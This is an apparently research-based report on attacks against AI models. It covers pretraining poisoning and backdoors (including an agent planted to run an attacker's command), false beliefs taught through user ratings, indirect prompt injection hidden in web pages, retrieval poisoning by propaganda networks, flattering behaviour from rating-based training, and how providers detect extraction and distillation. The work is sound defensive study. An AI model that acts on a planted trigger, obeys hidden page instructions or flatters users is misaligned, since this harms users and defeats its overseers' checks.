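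A likely reason is that the trigger never occurs in clean text. Clean documents adjust the model's weights but don't teach it what should normally follow the trigger, so little of the training directly contradicts the poison. If the poison is instead a false claim about a well-known subject, the training data also contains many correct statements about that subject. The near-constant number should therefore apply best to rare triggers. The experiments with gibberish and language switching don't test how far it extends to other kinds of poisoning.

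These behaviours are also easy to learn. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safeguards.

### An agent that runs an attacker's command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained agents that turn a user's request into terminal commands, and planted a backdoor that makes the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The agents had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, and each was pretrained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Post-training used only clean data and had three stages: training on good answers, training on comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks that a program could check.

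The study compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was a type of file path that occurs naturally on the target organisation's computers, so the user's own request can set off the backdoor without further action by the attacker.

Hu and colleagues tested the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts. The table shows how many prompts led to the attacker's command at least once, and the share of all attempts that did. The figures are averages over three training runs.

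| Parameters | File path, any of 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting a prompt as successful if any of 32 tries produces the command makes sense when an attacker needs to succeed only once and many people use the agent. But the successes are concentrated on certain prompts, so repeating one of the others gains the attacker little. If every try with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of success, 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once, but only 10.5% did.

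Some of the difference between the two triggers, 92.7% against 10.5%, may come from the tasks used to test them. Hu and colleagues tested the file paths in requests to set something up on a computer, for which a command like the planted one is a fairly natural answer. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks and excluded set-up requests.

Without a trigger, the post-trained agents almost never ran the attacker's command. They never ran it on a standard test set of terminal requests, and they ran it in at most 0.06% of tries on the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed. Agents trained without poison never ran it, even with a trigger present. Hu and colleagues do not report the same check for set-up requests without the file path, so the evidence that the path alone sets off the backdoor is weaker.

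Benchmark scores didn't reveal the poisoning either. The 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general tests when pretrained with poisoned text and 58.3% when pretrained without it. After post-training, the poisoned agents gave exactly the right terminal command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent.

Post-training made the backdoor easier to trigger. In the largest model, the file path led to the command for 30.2% of prompts after pretraining and 92.0% after the first stage of post-training. The two later stages barely changed the rate. Hu and colleagues explain that the rate was lower after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the requests. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore badly underestimate a backdoor.

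All these figures come from poison that states as fact, in ordinary prose, that the trigger and command are connected. Hu and colleagues also tried poison that imitates conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger. The largest model then ran the command for only 3.2% of prompts with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string. They suggest that clean conversations in post-training easily overwrite an imitated response, but not a connection the model has learned as fact. The more effective poison is also harder for developers to filter out, because it is ordinary prose rather than chat transcripts.

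Indirect poisoning would make filtering even harder. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues optimised training text to teach a model a particular response to a particular prompt. According to Souly and colleagues, neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data. The optimisation uses gradients, so an outsider would presumably have to do it on a surrogate model and hope that the effect transfers to the target model.

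### Smaller doses for the agent

The 0.1% poison rate in Hu and colleagues' main experiment is about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. They also tried smaller amounts, but trained only one model for each setting. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter agent with the rare string, counting a success if any of 32 tries succeeded.

| Poison rate (share of tokens) | Poisoned documents | Prompts that led to the command |
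|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The smallest amount of poisoned text worked slightly better than the amount 20 times as large, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. The 20.0% figure comes from the best of three runs at that rate, and the worst reached 3.8%. With 250 documents, the backdoor failed completely in all five models they tried, which covered the three sizes and both triggers.

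That failure does not contradict Souly and colleagues' result. These documents were so short that 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the amount that produced gibberish. The run with 2,500 documents is a closer comparison. It used about 500,000 tokens, similar to the amount that reliably planted the simpler gibberish backdoor, but the command appeared for only 1.4% of prompts.

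The results at smaller doses also cast doubt on whether a fixed number of documents is enough for every behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens ran the command for 20.8% of prompts, compared with 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Contrary to the main results, the larger model with more clean data was much harder to poison. However, these are single runs, and the attack's success varies too much for them to be conclusive.

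### Poison that makes the whole model worse

Poison can also damage a model's ordinary performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this in models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. They trained each model with and without poison and compared the perplexity of the two versions on the same clean text. The relative increase Δ approximately followed a power law:

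Δ = P_poisoned / P_clean − 1 ≈ C εᵃ

Here ε is the poison rate in tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies because they wanted to measure general damage. They did not measure whether their poison also planted a working backdoor.

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks when a developer removes some of the poison. If a filter caught 90% of it, 1% of the damage would remain with an exponent of 2, 10% with an exponent of 1, and about 32% with an exponent of 0.5.

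Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent should usually be 2 under standard smoothness assumptions. A fully trained model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. A little poison shifts the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers, so at least one assumption must fail for real language models.

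Halder and colleagues explain this through rare but informative examples. In their simplified model, the chance of an example larger than t falls as t to the power −q, so a smaller q means more extreme examples. The model cuts off extreme values to limit the influence of poison, but this also loses some of the information in rare clean examples. With the best cut-off, the exponent is q/(q + 2) if there are few clean examples per parameter and 2 − 2/q if there are many. For q = 2, these give 0.5 and 1. When clean data is scarce, a single poisoned example can dominate the parameter it affects, so even a little poison does noticeable harm. They say it is still an open question whether the assumptions linking this result to language models are correct.

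In the language models tested, both C and the exponent a increased with model size. A higher C increases the damage, but a higher exponent makes the damage fall faster as the poison rate drops. If the power law holds at low rates too, heavy poisoning could damage a larger model more than a small one, and light poisoning could damage it less.

General damage to a model depends on the share of its training data that is poisoned, so adding clean data reduces it. Whether a simple backdoor works depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents, and it can work even when their share is far too low to affect a benchmark. A normal validation loss (the loss on clean text set aside for testing) is therefore good evidence against widespread corruption but almost no evidence against a backdoor.

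### Poison about one subject

Some poisoning attacks change what a model says about one subject without damaging it overall. Unlike backdoors, they need no secret trigger, so they affect ordinary users asking ordinary questions. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The models became more likely to produce harmful medical errors but did as well as clean models on common medical benchmarks.

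*Nightshade* (Shan and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to models that generate images from text. It alters pictures in ways people hardly notice, so that a model trained on them learns to associate a word with the wrong kind of image. Fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the model's response to a chosen prompt, because even a huge training set contains relatively few pictures of any one thing.

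For attacks of this kind, the most useful measure may be the ratio of poisoned to clean text on the same subject. Training data is likely to contain few correct statements about a small company or a rare disease to offset a false one. A developer who knows only the overall poison rate can't tell which subjects are at risk.

### Why model size helps some attacks and hinders others

In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, larger models were easier to poison. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when poisoning instilled preferences between companies, which post-training removed more thoroughly from larger models. Both studies held the poison rate constant across model sizes, so a varying rate can't explain the difference.

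Perhaps larger models learn more from every example, clean or poisoned. A planted preference for one company over another shows up in ordinary conversations, which are what post-training consists of. A larger model may learn a more balanced way of answering from them and so lose more of the preference. Post-training doesn't correct a backdoor with a rare trigger in this way, so the larger model keeps what it learned from the poison. If this is right, how well an attack survives post-training depends mainly on whether the clean data covers the situations in which the planted behaviour appears.

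The jailbreaking results fit this explanation, since safety training covers harmful requests even though it never includes the trigger. Souly and colleagues' results with German questions fit it too. The belief manipulation that persisted in Zhang and colleagues' models fits less well, because it has no trigger and should have faded. Their post-training data may have contained few comparisons of the products and facts in question, or the remaining effect may have been small.

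The form of the poison also matters, but studies disagree on which form works better. Hu and colleagues found that plain prose worked better than imitated conversations, but in Graf and colleagues' largest model, post-training completely removed the effect of text without chat labels. The studies differ in trigger, behaviour, model size and post-training, so no single difference accounts for the results.

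In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, which is consistent with Hu and colleagues' later result. However, they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning the models on large amounts of poisoned data, which someone who can only edit web pages cannot do.

### What is unknown about the largest models

The largest model in these pretraining experiments has 13 billion parameters, and the largest that also went through post-training has 7 billion. Souly and colleagues varied the training data from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of about 43. Training on 11 trillion tokens would be a further increase by a factor of about 42. If 250 documents were still enough at that scale, they would make up about 0.000004% of the data. The results don't rule this out, but the trend would have to continue over a further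 range proportionally about as wide as the one tested.

Commercial training also differs in ways that could help either the attacker or the defender. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training in which they give more weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how this stage changes the effect of poisoned text. Post-training at a large company is also longer and more varied than in these experiments. It might weaken a backdoor, or it might never include the situation in which the trigger appears.

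Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command. They did not test whether poison could cause more complex behaviour, such as an agent adapting its actions to the computer it is running on, or a coding assistant adding subtle weaknesses suited to each program. Such behaviour might need far more poisoned text, or a more capable model than the ones they could afford to train.

A developer could investigate much of this by planting a harmless backdoor in a test model and following it through the company's own training process. This would show how many poisoned documents it takes to implant one behaviour with one trigger. The test would have to include the final post-trained model and many tries per prompt, because Hu and colleagues' backdoor was far weaker before post-training and often appeared in only some of the 32 tries.

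## User input that becomes training data, and web pages read at answer time

The poisoned documents in those experiments represented text from the public web. The two-by-two division of attacks also has two mixed cases. A developer may train a model on what its own users type and how they rate the answers, and while answering, a trained model may read a web page that an attacker planted.

### How a chat becomes training data

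The provider stores the conversation, along with any rating the user gives, usually a thumbs up or down. It then removes conversations from accounts that have opted out or whose contracts forbid training, and samples and filters the rest. The developer can train the model to imitate the better replies, or use the ratings to make replies like the upvoted ones more likely. Reports of spam or abuse can also serve as labels for a separate classifier. The next version goes to every user, including those who never rated anything.

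An attacker has less control here than on a web page, because the user writes the prompt and chooses the rating but the model writes the reply.

Email services have learned from users' reports for much longer than chatbots have. In 2018, Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, described at least four large campaigns against Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping to teach the filter to let similar messages through to everyone. He described these as attempts, so they are better evidence that attackers try this method than that it works.

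Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case, but it is harder to interpret. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Tay was supposed to learn from its conversations, and Microsoft said that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, which it did not describe. However, Tay made some of the worst posts because users told it to repeat their words, which requires no training.

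In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, a clearer sign that user ratings can change a commercial language model. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to the problem. No attacker was involved. Ordinary users had preferred agreeable answers, and the updated model gave such answers to everyone.

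Under their terms at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could train on consumer chats unless the user had opted out. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic did not train on data from their business products or programming interfaces. According to its help pages, OpenAI could train on a whole conversation if the user rated a reply in it, even if that user had opted out. Providers revise these terms often, so an assessor should check the current version for each type of account. A firm that uses ratings from its own product to fine-tune a model creates the same exposure, whatever its supplier's terms.

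### Ratings that teach a false claim

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could insert false knowledge into a model through ratings alone. The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model about equally likely to give a true statement or a false one, then upvotes the response if it is false and downvotes it if it is true.

The even odds matter. If the model never gave the false statement, the attacker would have nothing to upvote, and if it nearly always did, an upvote could hardly make it more likely. The main training method in the study, KTO, shows why. For an upvoted reply, it minimises

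loss = 1 − σ(β(r − z₀)), with r = log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old is the probability of the reply under the original model, p_new is its probability under the model in training, and z₀ measures how far the model has drifted overall. The constant β sets how strongly training reacts, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Training lowers the loss by raising r. If a reply starts at a probability of 0.5, that probability can at most double, which raises r by 0.69, while a reply that starts at 0.99 can raise r by only 0.01.

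Hillel and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated replies. Of these, 200 were poisoned and 1,800 came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. They then asked the model about the planted content without the attacker's prompt, either as a choice between two answers or as an open question.

| Planted content | Chose the planted answer from two | Gave it in reply to an open question |
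|---|---|---|
| Invented creatures and things | 65% (5% before) | No effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | No effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

The false facts did not appear in answers to the open-ended questions, which are closer to real use, even when the researchers trained on 5,000 ratings and poisoned 40% of them. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, the model gave the planted content in 16% of answers. Insecure code was much easier to teach. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned the insecure pattern, so training only had to make it more likely, whereas a new fact has to displace what the model learned before. A coding assistant trained on user ratings therefore seems more vulnerable than the main result about invented animals suggests.

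As with poisoned web documents, the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% before any attack. DPO, another common training method, gave much weaker results of 11% for the two-answer questions and 5% for open ones, but Hillel and colleagues call its effects comparable.

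The researchers simulated the feedback logs rather than attacking a live service. GPT-5 produced the planted statement in 43% of attempts, but they could not train it on the ratings. A commercial provider may also discard repetitive prompts or limit how much any one account contributes. The study shows that a few hundred ratings can shift a small model if they reach training unfiltered, but it does not show how many would reach training at a large company.

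### Text that the model reads while answering

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds documents that match the user's question, adds them to the prompt, and asks the model to base its answer on them. A planted page can therefore affect answers as soon as the search finds it, which can be within hours. Its influence ends when it drops out of the search results, although a cached copy may delay this.

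A false web page's effect on chatbot answers can change quickly, as it did with the page about a journalist's talent for eating hot dogs. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that search interest in the topic was flat, so the page had little competition. On 25 February 2026, a reader of Schneier on Security posted an answer from the chatbot Grok that described the page as deliberately fake. By then the experiment had been in the news, and Grok presumably found the coverage.

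To attack a model through the web pages it reads at answer time, an attacker has to get a page into the search results rather than into a training set. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, in which the attackers first raised their sites' search rankings. One campaign posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

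### Instructions hidden in web pages

Those sites contained hidden instructions for AI agents as well as false information. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model will read while working for someone else. It works because the system puts the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page into a single input, and the model has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey. Like a chatbot, a misled agent may give a wrong answer, but it may also send a message or make a payment. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

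In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and three colleagues (2026) measured how common such instructions are. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 release, for 3,963 typical phrases. After checking the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles on the subject, they found 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000.

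Site operators had placed 81% of these instructions themselves. Only 1.8% were in comments or other user posts, which makes comment sections a minor source of injected instructions so far, though they are a promising place to plant training data. Adding results from two search services for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387. The table groups them by apparent aim, and some have more than one.

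| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract confidential information | 13 | 10 |

Site owners write many of these instructions to keep AI systems away. About 70% sit in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code or headers sent with the page, so a person who checks a suspicious page in a browser will usually miss them.

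Injected instructions can stay on a page for a long time, but the evidence is mixed. Of the pages that contained an injection in October 2025 and had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained one in that copy. The figure leaves out injections that owners removed before October 2025. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited the pages in January 2026, 34% of the instructions in the visible structure of the page were gone.

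They also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the instructions, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%, including six in which the model also warned about it. The rate was 3.9% when the software had reduced the page to plain text (8% for the smallest models) and 1.1% when it kept the HTML code, which shows the model that text is hidden. The HTML rate was lower partly because some pages were too long for some models to process.

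These figures describe crude instructions and a harmless task. Khodayari and colleagues did not test complete agents, and searching for known phrases misses disguised or non-English instructions. Google similarly searched Common Crawl and also found mostly pranks, attempts at self-promotion and simple experiments. It saw a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, but gave no absolute numbers. The 1.6% figure therefore reflects what was on the web and does not measure what a skilled attacker could achieve.

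### The Pravda network

The most disputed case of planted web text is the Pravda network, which republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators and uses no hidden instructions. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network had about 150 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* reports that it had grown to 370 sites and about six million articles a year by 2025.

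Few people read these sites, so the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suspected that the sites were meant for machines to read. Members of the group call this "LLM grooming" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and describe it as corrupting the language models themselves. The Alliance for Securing Democracy also states that the articles enter the training data of major chatbots.

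The figure that made the claim famous came from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to "the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots". The test result is consistent with the chatbots having learned the stories in training or having read them on web pages while answering.

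*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published by the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, offers another explanation: data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times in each of two countries, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. All the Pravda citations came in reply to NewsGuard's questions or to very specific ones modelled on Pravda articles, and none came in reply to questions about widely debunked stories.

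The study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false, but its own sample of 13 questions is small. Later results vary just as widely. A writer for the University of Technology Sydney (2025) informally repeated some tests in November and saw no Pravda citations. NewsGuard's January 2026 test found false claims in half the answers, but covered only five stories.

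Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose its questions from data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%, but many of these answers attributed the claim to someone else or questioned it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all 128 answers and Mistral in about 34%.

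| Test | Questions | Answers that repeated the claim |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13, some on widely debunked stories | 5% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Five false stories | 50% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Only topics with little mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% |

The table does not show that chatbots are getting worse, because the questions and counting rules changed each time. It does suggest that results depend heavily on the topic. The language of the question also matters. In a test described by Pplware, Microsoft's Copilot correctly rejected a false story about a Danish student's death when asked in English or French, but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian.

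The data-void explanation is convincing for answers that cite a Pravda page, since the chatbot evidently found the page while answering. It is a weaker argument against training effects. The researchers reason that successful grooming should produce Pravda citations across all kinds of question, but poisoned training data would probably also work best on obscure topics, where few correct documents compete with it. A data void also doesn't rule out manipulation, because a campaign can deliberately pick topics that nobody else covers.

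Published tests so far support the retrieval explanation for many answers, but they do not establish that Pravda articles changed any commercial model in training. Some coverage combines the two explanations. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* cites the finding about 250 poisoned documents when describing the network, although those documents taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger, not to repeat a political claim. The same article reports that the German broadcaster NDR found Pravda cited in answers to 2 of 30 queries.

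### Tests that separate training from retrieval

The most direct way to test whether a false claim came from training or from a web page read at answer time is to switch search off and ask again. A programming interface is better for this than a chat page because the tester can see which tools the model has. If the false claim disappears, the model was probably repeating something it had just read. Training may still have made it more likely to repeat that page's claim, but this test would not detect that.

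If the claim remains, the model may have learned it, or it may be guessing. Zephyr chose false financial headlines 34% of the time before Hillel and colleagues had poisoned anything. The tester should also include similar invented claims that no website has published. If the model accepts these as often as the planted claims, the test gives no evidence that it learned the planted ones. Even a real difference does not identify the source, since the model could have learned the claim from a newspaper article that debunked it.

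Dates can rule out training as the source of a claim that a model repeats. For its October 2026 report, the Global Disinformation Index asked chatbots whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, as Russian state media had claimed on 19 July. Claude quoted the state media report, and Mistral confirmed the claim "as of August 2026". A model that finished training before 19 July could not have learned the claim in training. If a claim is older than the end of training, dates can't show whether the model learned it then or read it on the web when answering. Dates can also mislead, because the developer's stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, while post-training used newer material, and a website can put a false date on an article.

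A system's citations are useful but incomplete evidence of what it read. Sadeddine and colleagues note that models may cite a page that repeats the original source, or invent a source. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so a lack of links does not show that an answer came from training data. False claims can also reach a model through credible-looking sites. The think tank Demos calls planting false material on such sites "RAG poisoning", according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

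A tester who can block websites can do more than read citations. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites had appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and afterward they appeared for only one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of the 34, but the test had too few answers to show whether blocking helps. Agreement that persists after blocking isn't evidence that the model learned the claim in training, because unlisted sites may carry the same story.

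Comparing model versions gives the best outside evidence of an effect on training. The tester asks an older and a newer version the same questions with search off, where only the newer one finished training after the campaign began. Since the versions also differ in other ways, the tester should subtract any change on comparable claims that nobody planted:

effect = (planted_new − planted_old) − (control_new − control_old)

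Suppose acceptance of the planted claims rises from 10% to 25% between the older model and the newer one, while acceptance of the control claims rises from 8% to 20%. The newer model accepts claims of both kinds more often, and only 3 of the 15 points are specific to the planted claims. Even a much larger difference could come from other sites that spread the same claims. The tester also may not be able to run the comparison if the provider has retired the older model.

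Each test needs many repetitions. Mistral's eight answers about Volnoye ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. If a model repeats a claim in 10% of its answers, a tester who asks eight times has a 43% chance of never seeing it.

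## Detecting attacks at the interface

An outside tester sees only a model's answers, but the provider of a hosted model also sees each query's content, the account that sent it, that account's payment details, the network address and the time. This metadata can expose an attack even when the content is harmless. If a hundred accounts were opened in the same week, share a payment card and send similar requests at the same time, they probably belong to one customer.

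Single-query detection examines each input alone, so it needs no stored history and can block an attack at the first attempt. Stateful detection examines one account's history and can find attacks whose queries each look ordinary, but the provider has to keep what customers send, which some business contracts prohibit. Linked-account detection uses payment details, addresses or timing to group accounts that seem to have the same owner, then examines their combined traffic.

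### Why history helps

Suppose a provider scores every query for how much it resembles an attack, on a scale where ordinary queries average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and hostile queries average 0.1. A single score is almost useless, because a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary queries flags only 1.3% of hostile ones.

The provider can instead add up the scores of n queries. If the queries are independent, a hostile total averages 0.1n, while ordinary totals vary around zero with a standard deviation of √n. The difference is therefore

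0.1n / √n = 0.1√n standard deviations

With 100 queries, this is 1 standard deviation. With 10,000 queries it is 10, which is far too much to be chance.

If an attacker spreads those 10,000 queries over 100 accounts, the difference for each account falls back to 1, which about one in six ordinary accounts exceed. The provider can recover the full difference of 10 by linking the accounts.

Real queries are not independent, however. A firm that runs the same unusual task all day will have an unusual total without any hostile purpose. If the scores within each account had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of a total over 10,000 queries would be about 1,005 instead of 100. The difference would shrink from 10 standard deviations to 1, and more queries would hardly increase it. The provider then needs other evidence, such as how the account pays.

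### Why most alarms are false

A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 95% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It therefore flags 95 hostile accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. A provider that banned every flagged account would lose more than ten honest customers for each attacker it removed.

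A second check on the flagged accounts helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also catches 95% of hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 90 hostile and 10 innocent accounts remain flagged. Two checks that both rely on content may wrongly flag the same unusual customers, so it is better to pair a content check with one that uses payment or network data.

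The provider can also respond less harshly when it is unsure whether an account is malicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes asking the holders of suspicious accounts to verify their identity and banning those who fail. An honest customer can then keep access after a short delay.

### Looking for near-copies

The query-based attacks on image classifiers described earlier send thousands of nearly identical images. The first stateful detector for such attacks looked for similar images within each account, so an attacker with several accounts could bypass it.

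Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares each image with earlier images from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into short stretches and hashes each stretch. A small change to the image leaves many stretches identical after rounding, so the two versions share many hashes. Blacklight flags an image that shares too many hashes with any earlier image. It compares only a selection of the hashes, which makes it fast enough to search a large database.

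*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes how attackers adapted by randomly changing their queries so that the detector no longer recognises them as similar. A defender can respond by flagging images that are less alike, but this also catches innocent customers, such as one who submits a series of stills from a security camera.

Lee and colleagues propose a revision with two phases. The first looks for similar images, using secret randomness in the comparison so that attackers can't predict how it works. The second examines the model's scores for those images in the order they arrived. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the scores over time. The first phase can flag more images because the second discards many false alarms. A provider can run the second phase even if it shows customers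 only labels, since it computes the scores anyway.

The revised method detected up to 100% of attack sequences in tests with the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, Square Attack and one other attack. It raised false alarms on at most 6% of harmless sequences. The best earlier detector caught 97% but had a false alarm rate of 42%. The revised method also withstood one of the adaptive attacks that had weakened Blacklight.

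A false alarm rate of 6% is still high. If ordinary customers behaved like the harmless test sequences, it would produce about 60,000 false alarms among the million accounts above. Lee and colleagues also assume that the scores of successive frames in an ordinary video are independent. That seems doubtful for a slowly changing scene, where neighbouring frames should get similar scores.

### Finding extraction traffic

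Someone copying a language model may ask about thousands of different things, so looking for near-duplicate queries is less useful. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) instead tests whether a whole batch of queries differs from the provider's usual traffic.

Their detector uses a small language model to turn each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares 1,500 incoming queries with batches of 1,500 past queries that the provider considers harmless, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

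MMD² = average similarity within the incoming batch + average similarity within the harmless batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If both batches contain the same mix of queries, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If many incoming queries concentrate on something unusual, they resemble each other more than they resemble past traffic, and the result rises. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing harmless batches with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

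Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 combinations of hostile and normal queries. The table compares it with PRADA, a detector from 2019, and with Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual an individual query is. The last four columns show the share of batches each method flagged, depending on how many queries were hostile.

| Detector | False alarms | 5% hostile | 10% hostile | 25% hostile | 100% hostile |
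|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance detected more of the batches with 5% hostile queries, but flagged one harmless batch in seven. The MMD detector is the most practical of the three.

A commercial service would probably have a false alarm rate above 0.3%. In each test, the harmless batches came from the same dataset as the reference traffic, such as film reviews or news articles. A real provider constantly gains customers with new uses, whose queries, like an attacker's, differ from past traffic. Even at 0.3%, a service that checked a billion queries a day in batches of 1,500 would get about 2,000 false alarms daily.

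### Limiting what the answers teach

A provider can also make its answers less useful for distillation. Providers mainly protect the reasoning that many models write before they answer, because a student model learns more from worked steps than from a result alone. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of this reasoning and encrypts the full version. With Claude Fable 5.1, it also stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier messages on which the reasoning depends. Such edits are a common way to get the model to reveal its reasoning.

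These barriers have to withstand many attempts. According to Anthropic, one company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. The vast majority failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Summaries also prevent honest customers from checking how the model reached its answer.

Other defences change the model's answers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) adjusts which tokens a model picks so that its reasoning remains useful to a reader but teaches a student model less. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers.

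That advice is risky when most alarms are false. In the example with a million accounts, about 1,000 innocent customers and 95 attackers would get altered answers. Because the answers would be only subtly worse, those customers might never know to complain, as they would if they lost their accounts. The agencies also warn that distillers check the quality of answers to detect such measures, so attackers may notice the change before customers do.

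### The accusations of February 2026

The best-documented real attacks through an interface are the distillation campaigns that American developers reported in 2026. Nearly all the evidence comes from companies accusing their competitors.

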